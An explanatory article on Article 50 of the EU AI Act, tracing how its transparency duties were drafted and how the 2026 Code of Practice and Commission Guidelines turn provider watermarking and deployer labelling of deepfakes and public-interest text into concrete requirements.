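# Article 50 of the EU AI Act and the code of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content

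## What Article 50 requires and how it was written, 2021 to 2024

Article 50 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act) sets out when people must be told that they are dealing with an AI system or with content made by one. Most of it concerns generative AI, where it divides the duties between those who offer a system and those who use it. Suppose a company offers an image generator in the EU, and an advertising agency uses it to make a convincing fake photograph of a famous actor drinking a lemonade. The company must ensure that the picture is marked, which means that it carries a signal, such as a watermark or signed metadata, that lets software recognise it as AI-generated. The agency must label the picture when publishing it, which means telling viewers, in a form they can see, that it is AI-generated.

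Under the Act, the company is a provider, meaning a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under its own name. The agency is a deployer, meaning anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. The picture is a deepfake, meaning an AI-generated or manipulated image, audio recording or video that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic, so a fabricated photograph of a flooded airport would also count.

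A fan who makes the same picture of the actor to amuse her friends does not have to label it, because the definition of a deployer excludes private use. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how social media platforms label AI content, notes that this exception could apply to a large share of the people who make and share such material. So for much of what circulates online, the provider's mark is the only disclosure that Article 50 requires.

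Several public bodies help apply these duties. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act and can add to it through implementing acts, which are binding measures it adopts under powers set out in an EU law. The AI Office, part of the Commission, helps implement the Act. The AI Board, made up of representatives of the member states, advises on the Act and assesses codes of practice. Market surveillance authorities, most of them national, check whether providers and deployers comply.

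### The drafting

The Commission put forward its proposal on 21 April 2021. The provision was then Article 52, and *New EU AI legislation*, by the advocacy group Knowledge Ecosystem International, quotes its three duties. Providers had to design chatbots and similar systems so that people would know they were talking to an AI system. Users of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation (software that sorts people by traits such as age or ethnic origin) had to tell the people exposed to it. Users of a system that produced deepfakes had to disclose that the content was artificial. The European Commission's *COM Proposal 2021-04-21* (2021) used "user" to mean what "deployer" means now, with the same exclusion of private use. The deepfake duty did not apply to authorised police work or, far more broadly, where an exemption was necessary for free expression or the freedom of the arts and sciences.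 Providers of the systems that generated content did not have to mark it. The article did not cover written text, and it had no paragraph on codes.

Angelica Fernandez, a legal scholar at the University of Luxembourg, was surprised that the proposal covered deepfakes, given how hard they are to define. She was also concerned about enforcement.

The Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022. National ambassadors had approved the text on 18 November (Council of the European Union, 2022). That was twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which helps to explain why the Council's version of Article 52 still had nothing on marking. The Council did narrow the exception for free expression to works that are evidently creative, satirical, artistic or fictional. It also required clear notice no later than a person's first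 exposure to the content, and preserved other transparency duties in EU and national law. All of these changes influenced the final article.

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. It would have narrowed the labelling duty to depictions of people who appear to say or do things they never said or did, without their consent. The label would have been stricter, naming whoever made the content whenever possible. Parliament also extended the duty to text, although its definition of a deepfake, in a separate amendment, covered only audio, images and video. It replaced the exemption for artistic works with a lighter form of disclosure, which became law. Providers of generative AI would have had to follow the chatbot rule, but Parliament did not require them to mark their systems' output.

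None of the three institutions brought a marking duty to their negotiations (the "trilogues"). The Council's presidency outlined one in a note of 17 October 2023 (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). Citing the possible impact on "the information ecosystem", it suggested requiring providers of systems that generate output to ensure that the output is detectable as artificial.

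Six weeks later, the idea appeared as draft law in a Council of the European Union note dated 28 November 2023. The wording was close to the final text, but it would have applied to providers of general-purpose AI models, the large models on which other companies build applications. Codes of practice were to cover the technical solutions. A provider could demonstrate compliance by following a code that the Commission had approved or by showing other adequate means of compliance.

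The duty to disclose AI-generated text and the paragraph on codes of practice date from the same weeks. On 1 December 2023, the Council of the European Union issued a correction that shows the draft agreement before and after the change. Both versions require disclosure of AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and they place this duty where the Commission's exception for free expression had stood. Parliament had wanted to include text in the deepfake duty, but the negotiators gave it a separate subparagraph and exempted text that has undergone human review or editorial control and for which someone is responsible. Both versions also empower the Commission to adopt implementing acts on labelling and detection, but only the corrected version adds that it "may encourage and facilitate" codes of practice. Codes therefore entered the labelling article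 alongside a power to make binding rules, less than a week before the last trilogue opened on 6 December.

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the final compromise text of 26 January, put the marking duty in paragraph 1a and applied it to providers of AI systems instead of models. The negotiators also added implementation costs to the factors for judging a technical solution, and wrote in exceptions for standard editing and insubstantial changes. On codes, they changed "may" to "shall" and replaced the Commission with the AI Office. They limited the free-standing power to adopt implementing acts to approving codes or making up for an inadequate one. Parliament endorsed the Act on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, according to European Sources Online. The Official Journal published it on 12 July 2024 as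 Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, with Article 52 renumbered as Article 50.

Because of the switch from models to systems, a company that builds a picture app on somebody else's model must now ensure that the app's output is marked, while a firm that only supplies the model does not have to. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) identifies two further consequences: providers of open-source systems are not exempt, and the duty is likely to reach many providers outside the EU, because people in the EU use their apps.

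The lawmakers gave their reasons in the recitals, the explanatory statements that precede the articles of an EU law and guide their interpretation. In recital 133 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which covers marking, they wrote that synthetic content had become increasingly hard to tell from authentic content. They feared misinformation and manipulation at scale, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception. They also noted that a model's developer can build in the marking, which makes the app provider's task easier. In recital 134 they treated the deployer's label as an addition to the provider's technical measures and explained why it need not obstruct artistic freedom. Recital 135 concerns codes, which may help to make detection tools accessible and to involve platforms and fact-checkers, though the duties apply whether or not such codes exist.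 Recital 136 links the article to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Marks and labels should help large platforms to manage risks, but a label has no bearing on whether content is illegal, so a platform that receives a complaint about a deepfake must judge the deepfake's legality by the ordinary rules.

### The adopted article

Article 50 applies whether or not a system counts as high-risk, the class that carries the Act's heaviest requirements for lawful systems. A system falls under Article 50 because of its specific use, as Barata Mir (2025) explains in *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems*, a paper published by the technology industry association CCIA.

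Paragraph 1 requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Paragraph 3 requires deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation systems to inform the people exposed to them.

Under the marking duty in paragraph 2, providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must ensure that the outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Outputs must be both marked and detectable, so a mark that no tool can read would not be enough. The technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The duty has exceptions, mainly for assistive editing.

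The labelling duties are in paragraph 4. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, with a lighter duty for evidently artistic or satirical works. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

Paragraph 5 requires that the information "referred to in paragraphs 1 to 4" reach people in a clear and distinguishable manner, at the latest when they first encounter the system or the content, and that it meet accessibility requirements. The cross-reference includes paragraph 2, which is odd because people do not ordinarily perceive a machine-readable mark. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) reads the marking duty as requiring providers to supply both a mark for machines and one that humans can understand. *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024) observes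 that paragraph 2 does not explicitly require a mark visible to humans, and concludes that the question makes no difference in practice. The drafting history favours the narrower view, that only a machine-readable mark is required, although a court would start from the current wording. The Council wrote the timing rule in 2022 for "paragraphs 1 to 3" of an article that had no marking duty, and the negotiators later inserted that duty between those paragraphs, apparently without revisiting the reference.

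Under paragraph 6, high-risk systems must still meet the requirements for that class, and deployers must still comply with any other transparency duties under EU or national law. For instance, a member state that already required advertisers to flag retouched photographs could keep that rule.

The European Commission's *Article 50* page now shows paragraph 7, on codes of practice, as amended by the Omnibus, a regulation of July 2026. Springlex's *Article 50 Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* preserves the wording of 12 July 2024. In that version, the AI Office "shall encourage and facilitate" the writing of EU-wide codes to help put into effect the duties on "detection and labelling" of AI-generated or manipulated material. The Act defines the Office as a function of the Commission and treats every reference to it as a reference to the Commission.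 The Commission may approve the codes by implementing act, following the procedure in Article 56(6). If it finds a code inadequate, it may adopt an implementing act "specifying common rules for the implementation of those obligations".

The reference to Article 56(6) is more troublesome because that provision belongs to the chapter on general-purpose AI models. In its original wording, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, the AI Office and the Board assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publish their view of its adequacy. The Commission may then approve the code and give it general validity across the EU. Articles 53 and 55 do not concern marking or labelling. The lawmakers had borrowed the procedure without adapting it, and paragraph 7 did not expressly provide for anyone to assess a code against paragraphs 2 and 4. The November 2023 draft had also made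 adherence to an approved code a means of demonstrating compliance with the marking duty. When the negotiators moved that duty out of the chapter on models, they put no equivalent sentence into the transparency article, so Article 50 as adopted in 2024 provided for codes but stated no legal benefit to following one.

### Why the detail went to a code

The presidency's note of October 2023 gives the plainest explanation. Its drafters wanted technology-neutral wording because there were "not yet consolidated technical solutions for machine-generated text", and they proposed leaving the specifics to standards or voluntary codes, perhaps with recognition by the Commission. The European Parliament's briefing *Generative AI and watermarking*, which followed the political agreement of December 2023, similarly found strong limitations in the accuracy and robustness of the best available watermarks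 and described standardisation as unfinished. Haste probably played a part as well, since only seven weeks separated the presidency's outline from the last trilogue.

Technical standards, which paragraph 2 mentions, could have served the same purpose. But *Transparency as Architecture* found that the standards available by early 2026 covered related matters, such as how an organisation manages its AI, and not the marking of outputs. That left the code, which independent experts drew up with the AI Office as facilitator. The European Commission published it on 10 June 2026 as the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content. The Commission describes adherence to the code as voluntary and the duties in Article 50 as legal obligations.

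Barata Mir defends the article's loose wording, arguing that overly detailed requirements could be counterproductive while the technology is changing. One would expect an industry association to publish that argument, but the lawmakers reasoned along similar lines. The loose wording does make compliance harder. *Transparency as Architecture* argues that a provider cannot tell from the regulation whether a particular watermark is "effective", how to measure whether it is "robust" under realistic processing, what "interoperable" requires across platforms, or what "reliable" means for a system whose outputs vary between runs.

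The exceptions are no easier to interpret. "Standard editing" plainly includes correcting a photograph's exposure, but people could disagree about whether it includes removing a stranger from the background, or about when a change "substantially" alters the deployer's input. *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* describes these exceptions for providers as a major difficulty and those for deployers as clearer. That seems right for deepfakes but less so for text, because the Act does not define "matters of public interest", which may or may not cover a football report or a restaurant review. It also sets no standard for how closely a person must read a text before "human review" removes the need for a label.

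## Turning the marking duty into technical requirements, September 2025 to July 2026

Two documents from the summer of 2026 gave the loose wording of Article 50(2) a more definite meaning. The code of practice of 10 June (the Code) contains technical measures for providers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) (the Guidelines), dated 20 July, explain how the Commission interprets the article. The Guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Code left definitions and exceptions to the Commission, so providers had the technical measures forty days before the final explanation of which outputs they applied to.

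### What providers have to mark

The European Commission treats marking and detectability as two separate requirements, so a provider must also give people a way to detect its marks. The four quality requirements apply to the marks and the detection tools together. A solution is effective if it lets people tell the system's output from other content, and reliable if it does so accurately in normal conditions. It is robust if it still works after someone has altered the content, whether by cropping a picture or attacking the mark. It is interoperable if detection works across systems, whichever technique each provider uses.

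The Act qualifies all four requirements by technical feasibility, the type of content, cost and the state of the art. The Commission judges feasibility objectively, so a small company is not excused because it lacks engineers, but no provider has to use a technique that is still experimental or not yet on the market. Cost and the type of content matter mainly in unusual cases. For example, a car's navigation system can rely on metadata alone if its output cannot leave the vehicle.

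The Act itself contains three exceptions. The exception for assistive standard editing covers preparing existing content for publication, such as correcting spelling, removing red-eye or reducing background noise. The exception for insubstantial alteration depends on whether the system changes the meaning, style or intent of what the user supplied. The European Commission treats translation and the colouring of black-and-white photographs as exempt, but not summaries, face replacement or imitations of a particular person's voice. Exempting translation is generous, since the system writes every word of the result.

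When a system removes someone from the background of a photograph, the provider must mark the result if the removal changes the picture's meaning and substance. Removing a minister from a photograph of a summit would do so, but removing a bystander from a beach scene probably would not. The remaining exception covers systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, such as an AI undercover agent. If the police used the same system to make recruitment videos, the videos would need marks.

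The European Commission also excludes several kinds of output from the duty, including source code (even with comments in ordinary language), single words, image captions, and messages between machines that no human reads, such as an AI agent's request to a website. An email that the agent writes to a customer does need a mark. Studios need not mark intermediate material when producing a film, game or advertisement, but the finished work needs a mark if it contains AI-generated content. Scenery that a game generates in real time can go unmarked if nobody records it, marking is not technically feasible, and the players know it is AI-generated.

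A further exemption covers industrial and business applications if the output is strictly technical and intended only for a limited, pre-defined group of professionals within the provider's and deployer's organisations, and if the company guards against its use outside them. Maintenance instructions for a factory's own engineers could qualify, but not the same instructions in a customer's manual. This exemption has a weaker legal basis than the others. Article 50(2) makes cost a factor in how good a technical solution must be, but does not mention it as a reason for having none. The Commission relies on the principle of proportionality, which a court might or might not accept as sufficient.

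### From the first draft to the final Code

In September 2025, the AI Office invited organisations to help draft the Code. It appointed six independent experts to lead the work. Kalina Bontcheva chaired a working group on providers' duties and Anja Bechmann chaired one on deployers' duties, each with two vice-chairs. The European Commission expected the drafting to take seven months and involve AI providers, developers of marking techniques, civil society groups and academics.

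In December, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2025) proposed demanding measures in *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, drawing on 187 written submissions and three workshops. Signatories would have had to record a piece of content's provenance chain, meaning its origin and each later change, including changes by people. Those releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would have had to build marks into the models during training.

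The draft also provided for several ways to recognise content whose marks were missing or inadequate. Fingerprinting stores a condensed description of each output for later comparison, logging stores the output itself, and forensic detection looks for traces that the generation process leaves in the content.

By March most of this had become voluntary. In *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) explained that they had made the elements that went beyond the Act's obligations voluntary. Agence Europe's report on the 5 March draft, *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers*, presented the revision as a relaxation, which is fair for most of the changes. However, the draft also newly required a publicly readable watermark on audio, images and video, so that people could find the right detection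 tool even after the metadata had disappeared. In June the experts made this watermark one of several options.

| Measure for providers | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the provenance chain | Required where technically possible | Optional | Optional, and less detailed |
| Marks built into open-weight models | Required | Dropped | Not restored |
| Fingerprinting or logging | Required where necessary | Optional | Optional |
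| Forensic detection | Required of model providers | Optional | Optional |
| Publicly readable watermark | Not included | Required for audio, images and video | One way to achieve interoperability |
| Watermark in free-form text | Required | Required except in very short text | Required above 200 tokens |
| Detection tool | Free | Free | Free, with a limited exception |

The Act's scope explains much of the retreat. Article 50(2) binds providers of AI systems, so it was doubtful whether a code for demonstrating compliance with it should impose duties on model developers. There were also technical reasons, and the December draft contained a warning about one of them. Marks in a downloadable model offer limited security because anyone who downloads the model also receives the watermarking key, at least implicitly. By June the experts had concluded that forensic detection was not mature enough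 to meet the Act's quality requirements.

Imperceptible watermarks stayed in the code, although Clifford Chance's *Making AI transparency work* (2026) had raised their feasibility and proportionality among four questions to the drafters in May.

### The final rules for providers

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, uses "will" for measures that signatories must carry out, and "encouraged" or "may" for optional ones. For audio, images, video and text in a file such as a PDF, signatories must apply at least two layers of marking. They can use marks supplied by a model developer or a specialist company, but remain responsible for the result.

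One layer is metadata, information attached to a file that records that the content is AI-generated or manipulated. The provider adds the time and a digital signature so that software can check where the record came from and whether anyone has tampered with it. Metadata is easily lost, for instance when someone takes a screenshot, which creates a new file without it. The other layer is therefore an imperceptible watermark in the content itself, such as a pattern of tiny changes to an image's pixels. A single layer is enough for a closed product like the navigation system. In future, a provider may also use a single technique if it can prove to the authorities that the technique performs at least as well.

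Free-form text, such as an answer in a chat window, cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. To create one, the system typically favours some words slightly over others, in a pattern that a detector can recognise statistically. A short passage has too few words for the pattern to show clearly. Signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words). Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the Code, treats anything shorter as exempt.

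The Commission's Guidelines exclude single words and captions from the marking duty, but not a 100-word paragraph, which the Code lets signatories leave unmarked. These positions are compatible only if nobody can yet mark such a paragraph reliably enough. If a reliable technique for short text appeared, the Act might require more than the Code does.

Signatories may add fingerprinting or logging, but cannot rely on either alone. They must try to preserve metadata marks on material users feed into their systems and, in most cases, prohibit users from deliberately removing such marks. They also must not offer or advertise tools for circumventing marks.

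For each marking technique, the provider must offer a free means of detection. A provider with fewer than one million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee if its tool is expensive to run and a single user submits an unusually large number of requests. Authorities, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society organisations never have to pay.

The general public must have access to the detection tool if they may encounter the content. For text, however, Bontcheva and colleagues allow providers to restrict watermark detection to verified experts, since unreliable results could mislead other people. Providers must delete content that people upload for checking as soon as the check is complete. Freshfields also lists a condition that detection tools run locally or on servers in the EU, but this condition from the March draft is not in the final text.

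Providers have to test their solutions before release and regularly afterwards. The tests must cover ordinary processing such as compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing and printing followed by scanning, as well as deliberate attempts to remove or forge marks. The Code sets no maximum error rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories can use their own, so two companies could report low error rates while measuring different things.

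The last requirement is interoperability, because someone who comes across a suspicious picture will rarely know which company's detector to try. Metadata must follow established standards from the start, but signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors interoperable. They can adopt a common access method that routes queries to the right detector, embed a publicly readable pointer to that detector in the content, set up a shared detector with other signatories, or use another solution that works comparably well.

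### An image and a chatbot answer

Suppose the fake photograph of an actor drinking a lemonade came from an image generator with 300,000 monthly users, whose provider has signed the Code. The provider attaches signed metadata and embeds a watermark before the advertising agency downloads the picture. The agency then crops it and posts it on a platform that strips out metadata. A viewer who submits the picture to the provider's detector should still get a positive result and be told that it is based on a watermark.

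She pays nothing to use the detector, though if it is expensive to run, the provider could charge a commercial monitoring firm that submits thousands of pictures a day. Until the interoperability deadline, she may have to guess which detector to use. If the agency had instead uploaded a real photograph of the actor and asked the system only to sharpen it, the provider would not have had to mark the result. The provider would have had to mark it if the agency had asked the system to replace the coffee in his hand with the sponsor's lemonade, because that edit changes what the picture conveys.

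Readers have less evidence that a chatbot's answer is AI-generated. Suppose a woman asks how a pension reform affects her and receives 400 words, or about 530 tokens, in the chat window. The provider must watermark the answer but does not attach metadata. The watermark lies in the choice of words, so it remains when she pastes the answer into an email, though heavy rewriting may weaken it. The provider can restrict text detection to experts, so the friend who receives the email may be unable to check for the watermark, but a fact-checker could. If the chatbot supplied the same answer as a PDF, the file would need both metadata and a watermark. An 80-word answer would need neither, nor would a spelling correction to her own letter.

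*Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice*, a 2025 survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues, examined 50 of the most widely used image generators and found adequate marking in only a minority. The survey predates the Code, so it provides a baseline but no evidence of the Code's effect. It also concerns images, for which providers can combine metadata with a watermark, and provides little evidence about chatbots.

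Bontcheva and colleagues rely on expert judgement rather than measurements to assess how well marks survive. They conclude that for most content, especially content that can spread online, no single technique meets all four requirements. The requirement to use two layers follows from that conclusion, but the conclusion does not show that two layers will be enough.

### Objections from both directions

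One objection to the Code is that its reading of "detectable" is too broad. An output could be detectable if it carries a mark that a suitable tool would find, and Article 50(2) does not expressly require the provider to supply that tool, let alone free of charge. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, states that the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act. The Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that providers that do not sign can demonstrate compliance by other adequate means.

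The Commission has a good case that some means of detection must exist. Recital 133 refers to solutions that enable detection as well as marking, and a mark that only its maker could read would do little for the public. The Commission's argument from Article 50(5) is weaker. It relies on a strained reading of "first exposure" as the moment when someone opens the detection tool to check the content. That reading also depends on the paragraph's cross-reference to the marking duty, which the negotiators seem to have created by accident.

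The Act does not contain the threshold of one million users or the deadline of February 2027. Providers outside the Code can depart from both, so the Commission's reply is correct on these points. However, those providers still need detection tools if the Commission's interpretation of the Act is right. Bontcheva and colleagues also blur the distinction between the Act's requirements and the Code's details by defining the measures marked "will" as ones that a signatory must meet to comply with Article 50, even where the Act allows other methods.

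WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works on video and technology, considered the March draft too weak on privacy, provenance, open-weight models and public reporting. It objected that the metadata measure had no privacy safeguards of its own, and proposed that metadata exclude personally identifiable information by default. It also wanted signatories to be able to delete personal details from existing records.

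The final Code partly addresses this. It encourages signatories who add richer metadata to leave out privacy-sensitive information unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it, but it includes no specific right to have personal details removed. In July, the European Commission came closer to what WITNESS wanted when it advised providers not to process information about a content's creator for marking and detection.

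WITNESS also proposed making records of the tools and operations used mandatory while protecting data that could identify a person. This would have answered the worry that a picture's full history might expose the person who took it. The experts nevertheless kept provenance information optional and trimmed it further by removing the March recommendation to note when a human had made an edit. They also did not adopt the proposal for public summaries of compliance and test results. Market surveillance authorities can request a signatory's compliance documentation, but outside researchers have no equivalent right.

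The most consequential disagreement is over open-weight models. WITNESS argued that people who run such models informally, including those who set out to spread disinformation, may have no duty at any point. It proposed that developers mark models during training, that those who adapt a model preserve the marks where feasible, and that hosting platforms check that the marks are present.

The final Code only encourages model developers to build in watermarking. WITNESS believed that a binding measure was within the Act's scope, but the European Commission says Article 50 does not cover models themselves, consistent with the negotiators' switch from models to systems.

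## Which deepfakes and texts must be labelled: the rules as settled by July 2026

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark almost everything their systems generate, but Article 50(4) requires deployers to label only deepfakes and public-interest text. A company can therefore publish an AI-generated cartoon or fantasy novel without disclosing that it used AI. Neither labelling duty applies where the law authorises the use to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. A police force with that authority could publish an AI-written warning about a terrorist threat without labelling it.

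### The deepfake test

Under the European Commission's Guidelines, content is a deepfake if it resembles an existing subject and falsely appears authentic or truthful. The deployer judges resemblance by comparing the distinctive features of the content and the subject, which need not be identical. Authenticity concerns where the content came from and how it was made, while truthfulness concerns whether it is factually correct. A clone of a presenter's voice reading her own column word for word could therefore be a deepfake.

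Whether content must be labelled depends partly on its context, but not on the deployer's intentions. Cinema audiences expect special effects, so a generated background in a film is unlikely to deceive them, whereas a generated scene in a documentary probably would. According to the Commission, the deployer must consider everyone who can be expected to see the content, not just the average viewer. Content may need a label even if only children or older people would take it for real. A deployer who publishes only on a subscribers' page does not have to allow for strangers copying the content elsewhere.

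Minor edits, such as correcting colours or removing a passer-by, do not usually turn a photograph into a deepfake, but substantial changes to the background of a press photograph may. An advertisement that places a real car in front of a generated landscape needs no label if it shows the car accurately, but a generated picture that makes an advertised product look better than it is can be a deepfake.

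### Does "existing" include what could plausibly exist?

The definition of a deepfake in Article 3(60) refers to "existing" persons, objects, places, entities or events. The European Commission interprets "existing" as covering anything that exists, could plausibly exist or could plausibly have existed. An image of an invented nurse in a hospital's brochure would therefore count if patients would take her for a real member of staff, but an image of a dragon, or of an elephant driving a car, would not.

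The article's purpose supports this interpretation, because a fabricated eyewitness can mislead people about a war just as well as a fabricated minister can. *Drowning in AI Slop* reports that the deepfake researcher Mateusz Łabuz had already argued in 2025 for reading the definition in light of its purpose, so that it would not be limited to directly identifiable subjects. The word "events" also supports this interpretation, because if only real events counted, a convincing video of an explosion that never happened, in a street that does not exist, might not need a label.

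The wording is harder to reconcile with the Commission's view. If "existing" means "realistic", it adds very little, because the requirement of false authenticity already excludes most content that nobody would believe. The resemblance test also becomes difficult to apply, because there is no original to compare with the invented nurse. *Drowning in AI Slop* met a similar problem in adapting the test to social media posts, and instead assessed whether the content realistically imitated a genuine recording. The Court of Justice could accept the Commission's interpretation because of the article's purpose, but a deployer fined over an invented face would have a respectable argument against it.

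### Who has to label

The European Commission explains that people must be able to see or hear the label without a special tool or any extra step, so a deployer cannot rely on the provider's machine-readable watermark or metadata for disclosure. A deployer may use a social media platform's labelling function if the resulting label is clear enough.

In an advertising campaign, the agency that generates the picture is normally the deployer, and its individual designers are not. A company that commissions the agency without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer either, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026).

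Private individuals do not have to label deepfakes they share in a personal capacity, even when they post them publicly. The Act excludes "purely personal, non-professional activity", and the European Commission's examples of this include deepfakes that individuals spread on social media in a personal capacity, although one could argue that a fake video of a mayor posted for a whole town to see is no longer purely personal. The exclusion ends when someone regularly earns money from the activity or acts in the course of a trade or job, so a paid influencer must label deepfakes. Other laws, such as those on intimate images, still apply to everyone.

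Platforms that only host such content are not deployers. The Digital Services Act lists prominent labels as one measure the largest platforms can take against systemic risks, but does not make such labels compulsory. In posts collected in August 2026, *Drowning in AI Slop* found platform-applied labels on only 33% of the deepfakes its annotators identified in sensitive contexts such as war and politics. If a private person posts a deepfake and the platform misses it, viewers may see no label.

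### A film, a satirical clip and an advertisement

A lighter duty applies to deepfakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous works. The deployer must still disclose them, but in a way that does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work. The European Commission interprets "evidently" strictly, so the ordinary rules apply if the audience might be unsure what kind of work it is watching. They also apply if the work combines creative and informative elements, as documentaries often do.

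A feature film that makes a living actor look younger, or recreates a dead one, contains a deepfake but qualifies for the lighter duty. Under the Code, the studio could disclose the deepfake in the film's description on a streaming service or on a cinema ticket, instead of placing an icon over the actor's face. Bontcheva and colleagues also mention end credits, which is odd because they require disclosure by first exposure, and viewers see the deepfake before the end credits.

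A doctored picture that mocks a policy by putting a politician in an absurd scene also qualifies, provided that people can tell it is satire. The satirist can place the icon beside the picture so that it does not spoil the joke, but the icon may be lost when someone copies the picture. A clip that imitates a news broadcast so closely that viewers could miss the joke needs an ordinary label.

The fake photograph of the actor drinking a lemonade does not qualify for the lighter duty, because it is commercial and shows him doing something he never did. PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026), a trade-press article that drew on the draft Guidelines, reported that the lighter duty does not extend to advertising. Under the final Guidelines, exclusively commercial content cannot qualify, but an advertisement may count as evidently creative or fictional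 in specific situations. An advertisement in which mice argue about cheese does not need even the lighter disclosure, because nobody would think it was real.

### Which texts count

AI-generated or manipulated text falls under Article 50(4) if the deployer publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The European Commission considers a text published if a fairly large and indeterminate group of unrelated people can read it, even behind a paywall. The labelling duty therefore doesn't cover internal company news, private correspondence, or a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it. A text informs the public if it is meant to communicate knowledge, opinions or facts.

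Matters of public interest are relevant to society at large and merit debate or scrutiny. They include politics, public services, health, the environment, consumer safety, and economic, scientific or cultural developments that may be a subject of public debate. The Commission's examples range from a summary of an article about a town council's decision to investor information on a listed company's website. Ordinary product descriptions are exempt, but claims about health, safety or sustainability are not. By that standard, a restaurant review would probably need no label unless it dealt with a matter such as food poisoning. A match report would need one only if it discussed a matter such as the public cost of the stadium.

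### Review and responsibility

To use the exemption for public-interest text, a deployer needs both human review (or editorial control) and someone with editorial responsibility. Suppose an AI system writes an article about a city's budget. The article needs no label if an editor checks it and the newspaper takes editorial responsibility for it. It needs a label if a volunteer economist checks it for an anonymous website where nobody takes editorial responsibility, if a consultancy takes responsibility but posts it unread, or if an automated site publishes it without either review or editorial responsibility.

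Bontcheva and colleagues define the "published text" that the Code covers as text that nobody has reviewed or subjected to editorial control and for which nobody holds editorial responsibility. Read literally, this excludes text that has only one of these two safeguards, whereas the Act exempts text only if it has both.

| Human review or editorial control | Editorial responsibility | Label required by the Act | "Published text" under the Code, read literally |
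|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | No | Yes | Yes |

The consultancy case matters most in practice because companies normally accept responsibility for what they publish on their own websites. The literal definition would therefore let many of them post AI-generated text that nobody has read without breaching the Code's labelling measures.

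Commitment 4 of the Code narrows this gap. Signatories that are not media companies must have policies for human review or editorial control before publication, and must ensure that someone holds editorial responsibility. A signatory that applies these policies to every text will meet both of the Act's conditions. But having a policy does not guarantee that every text is reviewed, and signatories do not have to document the review of individual texts, which will make lapses hard to detect. The commitment is also circular, because it provides for the review of "published text", which by definition nobody has reviewed.

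It is sensible to read the definition in line with the Act, which a voluntary code cannot change. The Code itself limits this part to content within Article 50(4) and states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A deployer should therefore label the text unless both conditions are met. The European Commission's question-and-answer page is also misleading, because one sentence exempts reviewed text without mentioning responsibility. The Commission's Guidelines state that both conditions must be met.

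For the European Commission, human review means that someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance of the text, and at least checks the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and exercises that power. Correcting the spelling or having another AI system check the article is not enough. If an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text, the exemption no longer applies. The publisher should also make it easy to find out who is responsible and how to contact them.

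Under the Code, labelling a text does not release its publisher from other laws. A practitioner's guide cited by PPC Land is therefore wrong to suggest that a label leaves liability with the AI system. The guide also describes the exemption as a trade, in which the publisher avoids the label but accepts full liability for errors. That is a useful warning for publishers who might claim the exemption lightly.

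### The icons and where they go

The Code's annex contains three free icons: a basic one with the letters "AI", one that adds "GENERATED" for fully AI-generated content, and one that adds "MODIFIED" for existing content partly altered with AI. Signatories can design their own label, but "AI" in capitals must be its main visual element. They can use another language only where national language law rules out the English acronym. AKOS's *Nabor ikon v slovenskem jeziku za označevanje vsebin, ustvarjenih z UI*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, presents a set of icons in Slovene and confirms that deployers may use other clear labels.

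Bontcheva and colleagues report that user tests in several member states assessed how well people noticed, understood and trusted different designs. Participants noticed all of them, but designs with an explicit word such as "modified" were significantly more noticeable and clear. The experts promised to publish the findings and methodology. The Code contains no sample sizes or scores, so readers cannot tell from it how large the improvement was.

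Despite these results, the Code only encourages signatories to add the word "generated". PPC Land reports a possible reason from the law firm Bird & Bird, which is that the word may imply that a work has no human author and so could weaken a copyright claim. The European Commission answers that a label does not in itself affect copyright protection. That is legally correct, but an opponent in a copyright dispute might still cite the label as an admission.

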